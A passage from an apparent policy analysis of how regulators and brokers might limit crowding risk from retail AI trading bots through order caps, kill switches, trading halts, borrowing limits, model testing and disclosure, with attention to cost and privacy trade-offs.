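| Broker's kill switch | Code to orders | Brokers |
| Trading halts | Orders to prices | Exchanges |
| Limits on borrowing | Crowded positions to forced selling | Brokers, crypto exchanges, regulators |

Limits on order size and speed mostly exist already. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors. FINRA's annual oversight report has a section on the rule (FINRA, 2025). Such limits stop one faulty program from sending a million orders, but they don't stop 20,000 accounts from each placing one ordinary $5,000 order.

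A limit on the combined orders of a broker's customers would address the problem more directly, but a crowd can spread over several brokers. If the 20,000 accounts with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 were split evenly among five brokers, each broker's customers would typically have net orders of about $6.3 million in the small stock, compared with $31.6 million for the whole crowd. A cap of $10 million per broker would usually let all of these orders through. A broker that did reach its cap would have to decide which customers' orders to refuse. Spreading the orders over an hour would be fairer but would not reduce the total.

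A kill switch disconnects programs altogether. In her June speech, Breeden called for "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, according to AGCC, which cites The Times. A single broker can already do a version of this by closing its software connection. If the broker disconnects the bots that bought on Monday, their stop-losses stop working too. This prevents a wave of selling but leaves each owner with a position that nobody is managing, and a crypto exchange will still liquidate it if the trader has borrowed too much.

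Switching off only one kind of order can be worse, as when brokers blocked purchases of GameStop but not sales. A broker would also need to identify trading agents to switch them off, so the agents would have to be labeled first. Without labels, a broker could only cut off every program, including the harmless ones, or let them all run.

Trading halts are triggered by price, so they work without labels. In the US, a stock pauses for five minutes when its price hits the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. For most of the day the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, the whole market normally stops for 15 minutes, and at 20% it closes until the next day.

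Halts would limit the damage when thousands of stop-losses trigger within a second. Much of the benefit comes from giving other investors time to notice that the price is too low and place orders to buy. The bots' rules are the same when trading resumes five minutes later, so any that were due to sell will still sell.

Many of a crowd's effects are too small or too early in the day to trigger a pause. In the earlier example, the crowd moved the small stock by about 2.4%, well inside the 10% band. The bands also start from the opening price, so they don't restrict the opening auction, where most bots that use daily prices trade. Exchanges do have separate limits for auctions, though. Crypto exchanges, where retail traders can borrow the most, have no common system of halts.

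Limits on borrowing act on the last link, forced selling. The programs would be as similar as before and their owners could still make the same mistake, but a trader who has borrowed nothing can wait for the price to recover. The Bank of England has said that its existing work on borrowing by non-bank investors might need adjusting if AI made markets more correlated. Limiting borrowing requires less knowledge about AI than any of the other measures.

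### Testing the assistants

Supervisors could also examine the source of the similarity. The easiest test would be to ask each popular assistant for "a profitable trading bot" a thousand times, in the words ordinary people use, and count the stocks, indicators and settings in the resulting programs. This would need no account data or new legal powers. Running the programs on the same prices would then show how often they trade on the same day.

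For trading agents, a broker could do something similar before replacing its default model. It would give the old model, the new one and a few rivals the same few hundred market situations and compare their orders, as Ross and colleagues did with 64. If the new model's orders matched one another much more closely than the old model's did, the broker could introduce it gradually and watch its customers' net orders.

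A test like this can't show what level of agreement is dangerous, because that depends on how many people use the model, which stocks they choose and how much they trade, and the broker knows these things only for its own customers. It also doesn't guarantee a remedy, since even mixing providers may do little if the strongest models respond alike. Breeden's suggestion of adjusting agents' objectives would do more, but an agent that holds back to protect the market might cost its owner money, and owners would presumably prefer one that doesn't hold back.

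Disclosing the model behind each order would be most useful after something has gone wrong. If a new model version misread a type of headline and thousands of accounts sold, investigators could quickly find the common cause. Disclosure would be less useful for finished code, because several assistants can write the same textbook rule, and identical orders would then carry different labels.

### Costs, privacy and the trouble with requiring variety

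Any such scheme would impose burdens now to prevent a harm that nobody has yet measured in ordinary shares. Robinhood's agentic accounts are still tiny. Fixed costs weigh heavily on small traders. India's exchanges, for example, require people who trade through software to connect from a fixed internet address registered with their broker, which is easy for a company but a nuisance for someone with a $500 account and a home connection. If the rules become too burdensome, some people will move to offshore crypto exchanges, where supervisors can see less and traders can borrow more.

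Labels also reveal information about individuals. A record of which assistant a person uses, when their program runs and what rule it follows would let anyone who obtained it predict their trades. Matching orders with prompts would be far more intrusive, since people tell chatbots about their debts, their health and their families. The House Democrats' letter asks whether any rules govern how AI developers use and sell the customer data that a brokerage connection exposes. Supervisors could avoid most of the danger by collecting daily totals for each type of connection instead of individual labels, and those totals would be enough to estimate correlation.

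Making people trade differently from one another would be much harder. Anyone can trade on the golden cross, and a regulator has no fair way to decide which of its followers must stop. US brokers must also make recommendations in the customer's best interest, so if an index fund is the best choice for nearly everyone who asks, a broker can't properly recommend something worse to some customers to reduce crowding. Baldinger's investors became more alike in this way and were better diversified as a result. Atkins's refusal to dictate which models firms use would also rule out requiring a mix of models.

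A milder option is to tell traders how crowded a position is and let them decide what to do. When the Bank of England wrote its 2025 report, the FSB was consulting on making more information about investors' combined positions public, as part of work on borrowing by non-bank investors. A broker could show a bot's owner that 12,000 other customers hold the same stock with a stop-loss within 1% of theirs. Stein's crowded traders lacked this information. Some owners would move the stop or buy less. But speculators could open accounts with the same broker to find out where the stop-losses are. The broker could reduce this risk by publishing only rough figures, a day late, but these would also be less useful to the owners.
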